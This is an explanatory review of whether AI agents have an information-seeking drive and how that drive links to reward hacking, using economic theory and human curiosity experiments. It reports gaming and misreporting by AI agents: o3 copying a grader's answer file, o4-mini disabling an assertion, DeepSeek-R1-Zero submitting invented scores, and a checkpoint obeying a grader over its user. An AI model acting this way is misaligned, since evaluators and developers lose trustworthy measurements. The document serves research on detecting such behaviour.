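# Information-seeking drives in AI agents and their link to reward hacking

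## Information seeking, reward hacking and where they meet

AI agents that run on language models look for information as they work by listing folders, opening files, running commands and reading the output. These agents are also known to reward hack, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The two behaviors overlap when the information an agent finds is the answer to its task. Economists measure curiosity in people much as they measure other preferences, by what a person gives up to satisfy it. The same methods might show whether an AI agent has a stable drive to seek information, and whether agents with a stronger drive cheat more.

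Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run in which information seeking and reward hacking overlapped. OpenAI's model o3 had to search a 50-megabyte service log and write out the identifiers that met certain conditions, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. o3 finished in two steps by listing the task directory, where it saw a file of precomputed answers, and copying the answers into its output. The file belonged to the scoring program, and the instructions never mentioned it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in agents' working directories under the name "solution.sh", but in many runs the agent listed the directory, saw the file name and carried on without opening the file.

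An agent here means a language model, which on its own only produces text, together with the program that lets it act, called a scaffold or harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a set of tools, such as a command line. If the model's reply contains a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back. If the reply contains no command, the run ends. Listing a directory and opening a file in it are therefore usually separate turns, and the model can choose after the first whether to do the second. Engländer and colleagues count the two separately, as discovery and interaction. They also found that the scaffold can change an agent's behaviour. When they added a file-editing tool, agents opened a smaller share of the solutions they had come across. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals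 for AI agents* makes the general point that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together.

A grader is the set of tests, program or model that scores the agent's work. Evaluations use the score only as a measurement, but reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily for coding agents, also uses it to change the model by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well.

Graders measure proxies for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing unit tests, which is a proxy for working code. Reward hacking exploits the gap between the two. NIST, the US standards institute, found a simple case when it reviewed its own test logs in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (a line that stops the program when a condition that should be true is false). The bug report suggested removing duplicate entries,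 but o4-mini turned the assertion into a comment, so the program no longer ran the check and the model's submission passed.

Usage of "reward hacking" varies a little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves the term for exploits that a model learns during training and uses "specification gaming" for unintended shortcuts after release. Thaman uses "reward hacking" for exploits that target a scoring mechanism. The broad sense, scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, covers all of these.

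Answer-peeking is reward hacking by reading a solution, hidden test or answer key that the task's designer meant the agent to do without. Unlike the o4-mini trick, it requires new information. NIST classes it as "solution contamination", separate from "grader gaming", the category that fits the disabled assertion. Grader gaming can also begin with reading, even when no answer key is involved. Thaman describes a run in which the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script for checking submissions, found that the script never loaded the trained model it required, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

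### When opening the file is cheating

Whether opening "solution.sh" is good investigation or answer-peeking depends on the instructions. If a user tells the agent to repair a program using anything in the folder, opening the file is good investigation, and ignoring it is a lapse. If the instructions forbid reading solutions, the same command is answer-peeking. The act is harder to classify when the instructions neither allow nor forbid it, as in Thaman's prompts, which describe the task and where to put the output but mention neither cheating nor oversight. It can then be both, because the agent has followed up something unexpected and relevant but has also avoided the work that the test was meant to measure.

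Researchers disagree about whether opening the file is good behavior. Engländer and colleagues think it is. They call it environmental curiosity, which they define as the capability "to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations", and they consider agents that ignore the file deficient. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hide the correct answer in a file system attached to games such as Wordle and flag every read of it as a hack, because the agent has retrieved the answer instead of computing it.

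Gui distinguishes honest work from hacking by how far the agent strays from what an engineer would ordinarily do. Running a routine command that prints a project's whole history is honest, even if it happens to reveal later fixes. Searching the version-control system's raw storage to recover a fix that nothing points to any more is hacking. Reproducing the fix from memory, because the model saw the code in training, also counts as honest. Any such rule leaves borderline cases. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic monitor had flagged and found three false alarms. In all three, the agent had listed the directory without using what it saw.

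For evaluations, NIST judges whether an agent cheated by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That is sensible if the aim is a valid test, since a leaked answer spoils the score whether or not the agent could tell that it was off limits. But it also means that a count of cheating records only what agents did. The usual measure is the hack rate, the share of runs in which an agent uses a prohibited or unintended shortcut, and an agent can raise it just by being thorough.

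### Four explanations for one act

Curiosity is the obvious explanation for a peek, and the hardest to pin down. *Metacognition of curiosity*, a psychology paper, notes that definitions vary and settles on a desire for non-instrumental information, meaning information that brings no immediate tangible benefit. By that standard a solution file is a poor test, because it is probably the most useful thing in the directory. An old server log with no bearing on the task would be a better one. An information-seeking drive, in the sense that matters for AI agents, is a stable tendency to obtain information that persists across situations and that the information's use for the task does not explain. (Theory can put a number on that use: the expected gain in payoff from choosing after learning something instead of before.)

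*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, based on mechanism. Under this test, a curious agent keeps a model of how its environment responds to its actions and improves that model from what it observes. It chooses actions for what they will teach it, and it retains the improvement after the observations have left its context window. The paper argues that current agents instead draw varied samples from a function that stays fixed throughout the run. It allows that where the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, we can conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated, not that it is absent. Even if the paper is right about the mechanism, a drive in the behavioural sense could still exist.

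An agent may also open the file simply because it keeps going until the task is done. *The Troy Moment* (2026) calls this persistence and describes it as a precursor of reward hacking, because an agent that keeps going when legitimate methods run out starts looking for a loophole. Gui's records fit this description, since the models typically made an honest attempt and began searching the repository for the fix once that attempt stalled. For convenience, we can call this a wish to finish. If it explains the peeking, agents should peek less when the task is easy, which curiosity gives no particular reason to expect.

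Reward-seeking is more specific than reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Plenty of reward hacking falls outside that definition. For example, an old game-playing program learned to circle a boat-race course hitting targets for points and never finished the race, but it had no concept of a grader. The paper also describes an o3 training checkpoint that did seek reward. It was asked for an odd number and told that the grader rewarded even ones, and it set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. A model that only wanted to finish the user's task would have given an odd number. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one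 behave identically, so a test has to use cases where the grader rewards something else.

The most mundane explanation is that some agents habitually read one file after another, and an agent that opens everything will also open the answer. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents and found that in the one built on Claude 4, about 60% of all transitions between actions were from one file read to another. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that agents' reads lead mostly to more reading and reasoning, but adds that agents may not need to work this way, since systems with no such reading loop can match them. In Gui's view, the habit is narrower, and models search for the answer because they learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked it. A general reading habit should lead agents to read a file named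 "notes.txt" about as often as one named "solution.sh", whereas Gui's shortcut would lead them to read "solution.sh" more often.

These can act together in a single run, and the agent's own account may not distinguish them. In the run where DeepSeek invented its scores, the model described this in its reasoning as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". That sounds like a wish to finish, but a reward-seeking model could have written the same words.

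All four concern what an agent tends to do. Whether it can find and use the file is a question of capability, and the data can make the two hard to separate. In NIST's logs, only o3 and GPT-5 solved security puzzles by finding published answers online. They were also newer and more capable than most of the other models, so the pattern may reflect skill at searching as much as an inclination to search. Gerson and Aditya, in a report from the MATS research programme, list three causes of hacking that are not motivations: awareness of an exploit, the ability to use it and the perceived difficulty of the task. To even out awareness and difficulty, they tell every agent to study the game's code and have it play a practice game against a strong opponent before the one that counts. Engländer and colleagues tested ability by putting the solution directly into the prompt. Agents then used it and solved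 many more tasks, so inability alone does not explain why agents had ignored the file.

### What a stable drive would have to show

A single peek, or even a high rate of peeking on one test, is far from enough to establish a drive. The agent should also peek at a similar rate when retested. Individual runs can differ even when the rate is stable: an agent that opens the file 75% of the time will open it in all three of three runs only 42% of the time. The tendency also has to persist when the prompt is reworded, which is why Roth and colleagues write three paraphrases of each kind of prompt. Telling the agent to explore the folder, or forbidding it to look, changes the task, so even an agent with a perfectly stable preference may behave differently.

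The tendency should also carry over to other tasks, but the early signs are discouraging. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its hacking in another. Engländer and colleagues found that environmental curiosity did not carry over from the kind of task a model was trained on to a different kind. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. A drive might likewise be limited to one kind of task, such as command-line work, but then it would predict much less.

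An agent could pass all of these tests out of habit, because habits are stable too. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 recorded runs, finds that agents' behavioural profiles stay recognisable across code repositories and programming languages. A test therefore has to make the agent give something up for the information. Economists' standard evidence of a preference is willingness to pay, the most an agent gives up in money, points, steps or effort to get something. An agent that wants information for its own sake should seek less of it as it has to give up more, but should still give up something for information that cannot change its payoff. If the agent is only following a fixed routine, there is no reason to expect the amount it seeks to depend on what it has to give up.

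Most peeks fail this test badly. Opening a file takes one step, and o3's peek in the log task saved about six, so the agent gained by looking. Gerson and Aditya let their agents give up points for a hint that reveals an optimal next move. But the hint helps to win the game, so the points an agent gives up for it show how much it values winning. A test of the drive itself must make agents give up something, such as points, for information that cannot help them.

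Whether agents have a general drive to seek information and whether that drive predicts reward hacking are separate questions. An agent might read everything within reach, including the answer key, and then do the work itself. Another might have no general interest in information but still look at answer keys constantly, because it is reward-seeking or because it does not stop when stuck. The cause matters to developers trying to train this behaviour away. If it comes from a general drive to investigate, suppressing it could make agents worse at honest work. In the experiments of Engländer and colleagues, the prompt that most increased agents' investigation of what they found also gave the best results on the ordinary version of the test, which had no planted solution. If the behaviour comes from reward-seeking, developers might be able to remove it and keep the drive to investigate. No published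 study appears to have measured both reward hacking and how much the same agents will give up for information, so for now any link between the two is an inference from experiments that measured only one of them.

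## When theory says an agent should look at the answer

Economists usually treat information as an input to decisions, worth having only if it might change what the agent does. The expected gain from learning something before choosing can be written as a formula:

value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[payoff | a, s] − maxₐ E[payoff | a]

Here *s* is something the agent might learn, P(*s*) is the probability of learning it, and *a* is an action. The first term is the average payoff of the best action for each *s*, weighted by P(*s*). The second term is the highest expected payoff the agent can get without learning anything. If the same action is best whatever the agent learns, the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

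### What a peek is worth

Suppose passing a coding task is worth 10 points to an agent and failing is worth nothing. If the agent works honestly, it passes with probability 0.4 and can expect 4 points. A file in its directory contains a solution. If the agent submits whatever the file contains, it passes with probability 0.95 (the file might be out of date) and can expect 9.5 points. The information is therefore worth 5.5 points. If we deduct 1 point for the time and effort of reading the file, the agent still gains 4.5 points by reading it.

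On an easier task, where the agent passes honestly with probability 0.9, it expects 9 points without the file and 8.5 with it, after the deduction for reading it. Peeking therefore lowers its expected score by half a point. The two choices have the same expected score when the agent's honest success rate is 0.85.

A penalty makes peeking less attractive. If a monitor catches one peek in five and deducts 15 points for each one it catches, the expected penalty is 3 points per peek. On average, the agent still gains 1.5 points by peeking on the hard task, but it loses 3.5 on the easy one.

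Curiosity has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent values knowing the file's contents at 1 point, regardless of how it uses them. If there is no penalty, looking at the file is now worthwhile on the easy task.

| Net gain from peeking | Hard task (honest success 0.4) | Easy task (honest success 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff and reading cost only | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| With an expected penalty of 3 | +1.5 | −3.5 |
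| With curiosity worth 1 | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| With both | +2.5 | −2.5 |

An agent with no curiosity will therefore peek more on harder tasks, so peeking alone is not evidence of a drive to seek information. Peeking on easy tasks is better evidence, but still weak. If the penalty for reading were 0.3 points instead of 1, the incurious agent would gain 0.2 points by peeking on the easy task, and the penalty for a real agent is usually small because opening a file takes only one step. An agent that underestimated its ability would also peek unnecessarily.

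In the standard theory, free information can never make a decision-maker worse off, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, note an exception for strategic situations, in which other parties also make choices. A monitored test is one such situation. If an agent is penalized for reading a useful file, it can't avoid the penalty by ignoring the contents afterwards. An agent that leaves the file closed may respect the rule, or may just expect to be caught if it reads the file.

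### Separating curiosity from usefulness

Testing an agent for curiosity requires offering it useless information, and testing it for respect for rules requires forbidding something useful. Varying both whether the information is useful and whether it is allowed gives a test with four cells. In the table below, all three agents want to pass the task. The first cares about nothing else, the second is also curious, and the third also follows rules.

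| The file | Reward-maximiser | Curious agent | Rule-respecting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, reading permitted | Reads if the gain exceeds the cost | Reads if gain plus curiosity exceeds the cost | Reads if the gain exceeds the cost |
| Useless, reading permitted | Leaves it | Reads if curiosity exceeds the cost | Leaves it |
| Useful, reading forbidden | Reads if the gain exceeds cost plus expected penalty | Reads if gain plus curiosity exceeds cost plus expected penalty | Leaves it |
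| Useless, reading forbidden | Leaves it | Reads if curiosity exceeds cost plus expected penalty | Leaves it |

The curious agent is the only one that ever reads the useless file, and the rule-respecting agent is the only one that leaves the useful file alone whenever reading is forbidden, however large the gain. A real agent might be both curious and rule-respecting. It could then read both permitted files and neither forbidden one, so it would have a real drive to seek information that never led it to cheat. A test with a single permitted file called "solution.sh" would not distinguish such an agent from a reward-maximiser.

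For the test to work, the agent has to know that a file is useless before opening it, and it can't learn this from an unfamiliar file name. One solution is to offer the answer after the agent has made its final submission, when nothing it learns can change the score. Reading must also lose the agent points, because a reward-maximiser would otherwise be indifferent to a useless file and might open it anyway. With the numbers above, the curious agent would be indifferent too, since its curiosity and the reading penalty are both worth 1 point. By varying the penalty and recording the level at which the agent stops reading, the experimenter can measure how many points it will give up to see the answer.

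Causal influence diagrams can be used to check whether a file is useless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws a decision problem as a network of arrows from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its payoff. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable if adding such an arrow would raise the highest expected payoff it could achieve, meaning that the information has positive value.

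The running example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker, which it uses as a stand-in for physical activity, and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count. The program would benefit from observing physical activity directly, but the distance estimate adds no information to the step count. In general, a variable can be worth observing only if it carries information about a payoff the decision can affect, beyond what the agent already observes.

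For a planted answer, the relevant variables are the correct answer, the file and the score. The correct answer determines both what the file contains and whether a given submission passes, so the file is informative about the score. Once the agent has worked out the answer for certain, the file adds no information, like the distance estimate. An old server log with no causal connection to the task adds none even before that.

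The rule is better for ruling out incentives than for predicting them. If the diagram shows no connection, the information is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs, but a connection means only that the information is valuable for some probabilities and payoffs, perhaps not the actual ones. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that no rule based on the diagram alone could do better. They acknowledge that the rule cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that someone has to know the causal relationships in advance. The diagram for the coding task would look the same for the hard and easy versions, even though peeking helps only on the hard one. The rule also covers a single decision, whereas a peeking agent decides both whether to open the file and what to submit.

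### Why economists added other terms

People often pay for information that cannot help them, so economists have added terms to the formula. An early addition concerned timing. If a coin toss decides whether you receive $100 next week, the toss could happen today or next week, with nothing for you to decide in between. The standard theory of choice under risk considers only the probabilities of final outcomes, so it treats the two options as equal. As Dillenberger points out, the theory doesn't allow for preferences about how the uncertainty resolves.

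*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) presents a theory of choice for people who care when they learn an outcome. In a simple version with two dates, *v* is the value of the final outcome and φ is a function that converts future value into present value. If the toss happens today, the person averages φ(*v*) over the two results. If it happens next week, the person averages *v* first and then applies φ. Suppose *v* is 0 or 10 with equal probability and φ squares it. An early toss is then worth 50, the average of 0 and 100, and a late toss is worth 25, the square of 5. The person prefers to find out early when φ curves upward, as it does here, and prefers to wait when φ curves downward. If φ is a straight line, the timing makes no difference, as in the standard theory.

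Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, call this desire for early news a "pure psychic preference" and distinguish it from the value of early news for planning, such as learning next year's income in time to adjust one's savings. An AI agent would show a preference of the Kreps–Porteus type if, after submitting its work, it gave up points to see its test result a few steps early. But the theory concerns uncertainty about one's own outcomes, so it does not explain why anyone would read a stranger's server log.

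The information-gap theory of the economists Russell Golman and George Loewenstein does apply to cases like the log. An information gap is a question that a person is aware of but cannot answer with certainty. In the theory, people's utility depends on what they believe and on how much attention they pay to each belief. Learning an answer can improve later decisions, make beliefs more certain and shift attention, and Golman and colleagues derive a separate motive from each:

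desire for information = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention

Curiosity is the gain from updating beliefs while attention stays fixed. Under the theory's utility function, it equals the attention a question receives multiplied by the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two answers are equally likely, learning which is true removes 1 bit of entropy. If one answer is already 90% likely, learning the truth removes only about 0.47 bits, so with the same attention the person is about half as curious. A question that gets no attention arouses no curiosity. Motivated attention is the gain or loss from thinking more about what one has learned, and the possibility of a loss is why people sometimes avoid bad news.

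The theory can therefore distinguish between questions with identical probabilities. Golman and colleagues describe two football games that go into overtime with the same odds. A viewer who has watched one of them from the start may be much more curious about how that one ends. A preference that depends only on odds and timing would be the same for both games. In the theory, the attention a question gets depends on its salience and its importance, where importance means how much the possible answers differ in utility. Golman and colleagues found support for both effects in experiments on people.

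If something similar holds for AI agents, it complicates the tests described so far. An agent is less certain of the solution to a hard task than to an easy one, so reading the solution removes more uncertainty. Curiosity, like payoff, would then lead agents to peek more on hard tasks. Prohibitions could also backfire. Forbidding an agent to open "solution.sh" gives it a reason not to read the file, but also draws attention to the file, which might make a curious agent more curious. A fair test would mention the file in all four cells.

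### Curiosity as a reward

Reinforcement-learning researchers have built curiosity into agents as an extra reward that an agent generates for itself, mainly because many tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from them. In the simplest version, the agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the model's error, so more surprising observations earn more reward.

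In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. With one version of the method, the curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games, although they got no reward for points. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the patterns of remaining bricks become harder to predict as play goes on. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent tries to stay alive, and someone who saw only its scores might think it wanted to win.

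Rewarding surprise has a well-known flaw, the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents cannot learn to predict a random channel, so the television stays surprising. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a more general "curse of curiosity": an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime on things irrelevant to its reward.

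The usual remedy is to reward learning progress:

reward = prediction error before the update − prediction error after it

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing on average from random channels, because they produce errors but no progress. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace rewards for error and for progress to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. They point out that a single update gives a noisy measure of progress. Their method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the agent has learned all it can, and rewards only the error above that estimate. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, their agent learned faster and ended up with a more accurate model than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting unfamiliar places. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards improvement, and cites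 evidence that people track their own learning progress as they explore. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes subtracting penalties for observing, acting and computing from the reward for learning progress.

These definitions imply different reading habits. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep rereading a file that filled with new random characters every minute. An agent rewarded for learning progress would soon stop reading that file. It would read "solution.sh" once, if the solution taught it something, and then lose interest. Neither agent would prefer an answer key to another file that was equally surprising or instructive, so an agent that reads answer keys and little else probably has some other motive.

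### Do current agents investigate, or only sample?

The strict definition of curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for language-model agents comes from this tradition. It has four requirements, which they call "commitments": the agent must predict how the environment will respond, improve those predictions during the run, choose actions for what it will learn from them, and keep the improvement afterwards. A fifth requirement, that the agent decide what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work, where nobody has supplied the question.

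To show the difference between sampling and investigating, they describe two agents that study a new material. One generates various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The other predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative one and uses the result to choose the next.

They argue that several systems described as curious do not qualify. One training method gives a language model a "curiosity" bonus when its response has high perplexity, meaning the model assigned its own words low probability. This encourages varied writing but involves no prediction about the environment. Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of skills, learns from its environment but does not choose actions to improve its predictions. WorldLLM comes much closer to qualifying. It keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses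 about how its environment behaves, revises them as it acts, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions.

Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. One is that a language model already learns during a run, because its predictions improve as observations build up in its context. They accept that this could satisfy the first two commitments, but deny that it satisfies the third, because the task rather than the prospect of learning drives the agent's actions, or the fourth, because the improvement disappears with the context. Another objection is that agents with tools interact with a real environment. They reply that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, and cite Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents discover information and then fail to act on it. The last objection is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They answer that it normally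 does so between runs, too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

The paper's reply about in-context learning rests on the empirical claim that trained agents do not choose actions for what they will learn from them. Fixed weights don't settle this, because the network could already have learned to prefer informative actions. The paper suggests a behavioural test for the third commitment. Among actions that are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should disappear when researchers remove the internal signal behind it. Testing for the preference is close to offering the agent a useless but permitted file, but researchers can't run the second part of the test until they find the signal.

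The fourth commitment matters less for reward hacking, because an agent that forgets everything when its run ends can still be curious enough to open an answer key during the run.

### Would a curious agent cheat?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared what several kinds of ideal agent, including curious and reward-seeking ones, would do if they could fake their own observations. They modelled the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but it shows what an agent would do if it pursued a given goal perfectly. Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs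 it to show.

Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the existence of such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that the agent earns the maximum reward honestly if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). As with peeking, this threshold is lower when the agent does worse honestly. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent may need to be 91% sure that the box exists, but if honest work earns 0.1, 53% is enough.

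A goal-seeking agent would also use the box, to fake reaching its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent would use it to make its observations predictable. Ring and Orseau argue that only a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use it. This agent wants observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It already knows what it has told the box to show, so it learns nothing about the world outside from the box's output. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment".

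*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments". The 2011 paper adds that a knowledge-seeker's goals are too specialised to help with agents designed for other purposes. The original knowledge-seeker also had the noisy-TV problem: Orseau admitted in the interview that it worked only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever. A later version, which Orseau developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, does not count noise as information.

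Ring and Orseau's argument covers wireheading but not reading an answer key, so it doesn't show that curious agents avoid reward hacking in general. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" for interference with the way rewards are measured, and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. The delusion box shows the agent false observations, whereas an answer key contains true ones, so a knowledge-seeker would read a key that it could not predict. Because it does not care about its score, it would have no interest in submitting the answer unless the result might teach it something. For the same reason, it would have no lasting motive to tamper with its grader, though it might do so once to see what happened.

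The theory therefore predicts that curiosity will increase reading but not tampering. Most agents are also built to complete tasks, so curiosity could lead an agent to open the file, and the wish to pass could then lead it to use the answer. In this way, curiosity could raise the hack rate even though it gives the agent no reason to cheat. To detect this, researchers would have to record separately whether an agent read the answer and whether it used it.

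### Which assumptions hold for language models

All of these calculations start from a payoff that the theorist knows. A language model isn't given a set payoff for passing an evaluation, and it often never sees its score. Training on scores may have produced a model that acts as if it wants to pass, one that acts as if it wants to satisfy the user, or one that wants nothing consistent. The delusion-box argument is especially hard to apply to language models, because Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent observes its reward at every step. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking fits language models better, because it depends only on what a model believes its grader rewards.

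The theorems also assume that agents make the best possible choice, which may not be true of the agents that left "solution.sh" closed in the experiments by Engländer and colleagues. An agent that follows the value-of-information formula would leave the file closed only if it expected to pass anyway, thought the file was useless or thought it might be penalized for opening it. The first explanation is doubtful for many of these runs, because the agents did much better when the solution was in the prompt. The agents may not have considered how useful the file could be. So an agent's failure to open the file doesn't necessarily show that it lacks curiosity or respects rules.

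Information-gap theory relies on facts about human psychology. Language models have a mechanism called attention, but it controls how much each piece of text influences the processing of the others, which is different from having a question on one's mind. Experimenters would have to test whether a more prominent question makes a model more willing to give something up for the answer.

Curiosity rewards fit coding agents less well, because the graders that developers use to train these agents typically reward passing, not prediction error or learning progress. A model could still pick up something like curiosity from the human writing it learned from, or from thousands of tasks in which looking around helped it pass. If it kept looking when that could not help, it would have an information-seeking drive in the behavioural sense, even though nobody had rewarded it for learning.

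The four-cell test avoids some of these difficulties because it measures how an agent's reading changes when one condition changes, so the experimenter doesn't need to know what a pass is worth. But the test does need a penalty that the model tries to avoid. An agent that keeps giving up points to read a useless file might be very curious, or it might not care about points.

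## How economists measure curiosity in people

Economists and psychologists have often run the curiosity test from the last section on people by offering to sell them useless information. Many people buy it, but it is much harder to tell why.

### Selling early news of a lottery

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments with 40 people each. In the first, each person played about 110 lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. Before each result, participants chose one of two sets of five cards, then waited 18 seconds while the cards turned over one by one. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. The other set looked the same, but its colours were random. Participants knew that their choice could not affect the result, so the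 informative cards only let them learn it a few seconds early.

The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from wins so that nobody could lose money. The top price cut the expected payout from 10 cents to 7.5. Someone who cared only about money would never pay, and would have no preference when both sets were free. People chose the free informative cards well over half the time. They chose them less often as the price rose, but some still bought at 5 cents. Across all prices, they picked the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. If each price came up equally often, someone who always bought would have given up about 11%.

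The second experiment produced nearly the same averages (43% and 2.8%) and also varied how fast the cards turned over. People bought less often when the cards were slow, which suggests they were paying to shorten the suspense. Bennett and colleagues fitted a model in which uncertainty is unpleasant for as long as it lasts, and it described 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment better than one in which people care only about money. This was a weak test, though, because the money-only model predicts that nobody will deliberately pay.

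Bennett and colleagues also found that the average share of informative choices did not change significantly over the seven blocks of their first experiment. This is only weak evidence that each person's preference was stable, because some people could have bought more information as others bought less.

In *Real or bogus*, Chen, YeckehZaare and Zhang (2018) asked people directly for the most they would pay for a piece of information. 811 business and finance staff at an American university made choices in ten lotteries, and a computer picked one at random to determine their pay. They learned how much they had earned but not which lottery had produced it. To find out, they could state a maximum price from 0 to 4, and the computer then drew a random price from the same range. If the computer's price was lower than theirs, they paid the computer's price and got the information. If it was higher,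 they paid nothing and did not find out which lottery it was.

This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which gives people a reason to be truthful. Suppose the information is worth $2 to someone. If she states $3 and the computer draws $2.50, she pays more than the information is worth to her. If she states $1 and the computer draws $1.50, she misses out on a bargain. The staff already knew their earnings, so those who paid were not trying to end suspense about money, unlike the people in Bennett and colleagues' experiments.

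A price list measures the same thing through a series of simple choices. Chen and colleagues used one to measure attitudes to risk. In each of ten rows, participants chose between two lotteries, and the row at which they switched showed how much risk they would accept. A list for information might offer the answer or 10 cents in the first row, the answer or 20 cents in the second, and so on. The row where someone starts taking the money gives their price to within 10 cents. Someone who switches back and forth has no single price, which a one-number answer would hide. Checking for this is especially useful when a language model fills in the list.

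### Paying in clicks and minutes

Economists can also measure curiosity by how much effort people will make to get information. Golman and colleagues ran five online experiments, with 2,361 people in total, in which the information offered could not change anyone's pay.

Two of the experiments used picture puzzles. Participants who failed the last puzzle, and so missed a $2 bonus, could click a button to see the solution. Each click brought up a request to click again until the solution appeared, after ten clicks in one experiment and five in the other. Participants did not know how many clicks they would need. Of the 475 people who failed the puzzle in the ten-click version, only 7% did not click at all. The average was five clicks, so many people started clicking but gave up before seeing the solution.

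In the other three experiments, participants judged the emotions in 40 photographs of faces. They had to complete a dull, unpaid three-minute task to learn their exact score. The table shows what Golman and colleagues varied in each experiment. The click counts cover only people who had failed the puzzle.

| Information | What varied | People | Demand for the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solution | Whether this puzzle alone usually decided the bonus | 838 | 5.7 clicks if it did, 4.3 if not |
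| Puzzle solution | Offer made at once or a day later | 157 | 4.3 clicks at once, 3.2 a day later |
| Test score | Bonus of $1 or 5 cents for a good score | 470 | 42% completed the task for $1, 31% for 5 cents |
| Test score | Offer made within 15 minutes or a day later | 398 | 46% started the task if asked soon, 37% if asked later |
| Test score | Easy or hard test, so that good or bad news was likely | 498 | 59% completed the task after the easy test, 44% after the hard one |

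The fourth difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was clearer among people who responded within an hour of getting the offer (30% against 19%).

People put in roughly a third more effort to get the same kind of information when it concerned something that mattered more, or when the question was fresh. The amount someone will pay for information therefore depends on the situation as well as the person, and comparing two people's amounts is fair only if their situations match. The first experiment is also relevant to the idea of offering an AI agent the answer after its final submission. People could click for the solution only after it had become worthless, yet they clicked most when that puzzle had just cost them the bonus. Golman and colleagues suggest that a question still feels important for a while after the answer has stopped mattering. If agents behaved similarly,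 their demand for a useless answer would still depend on what the task had been worth.

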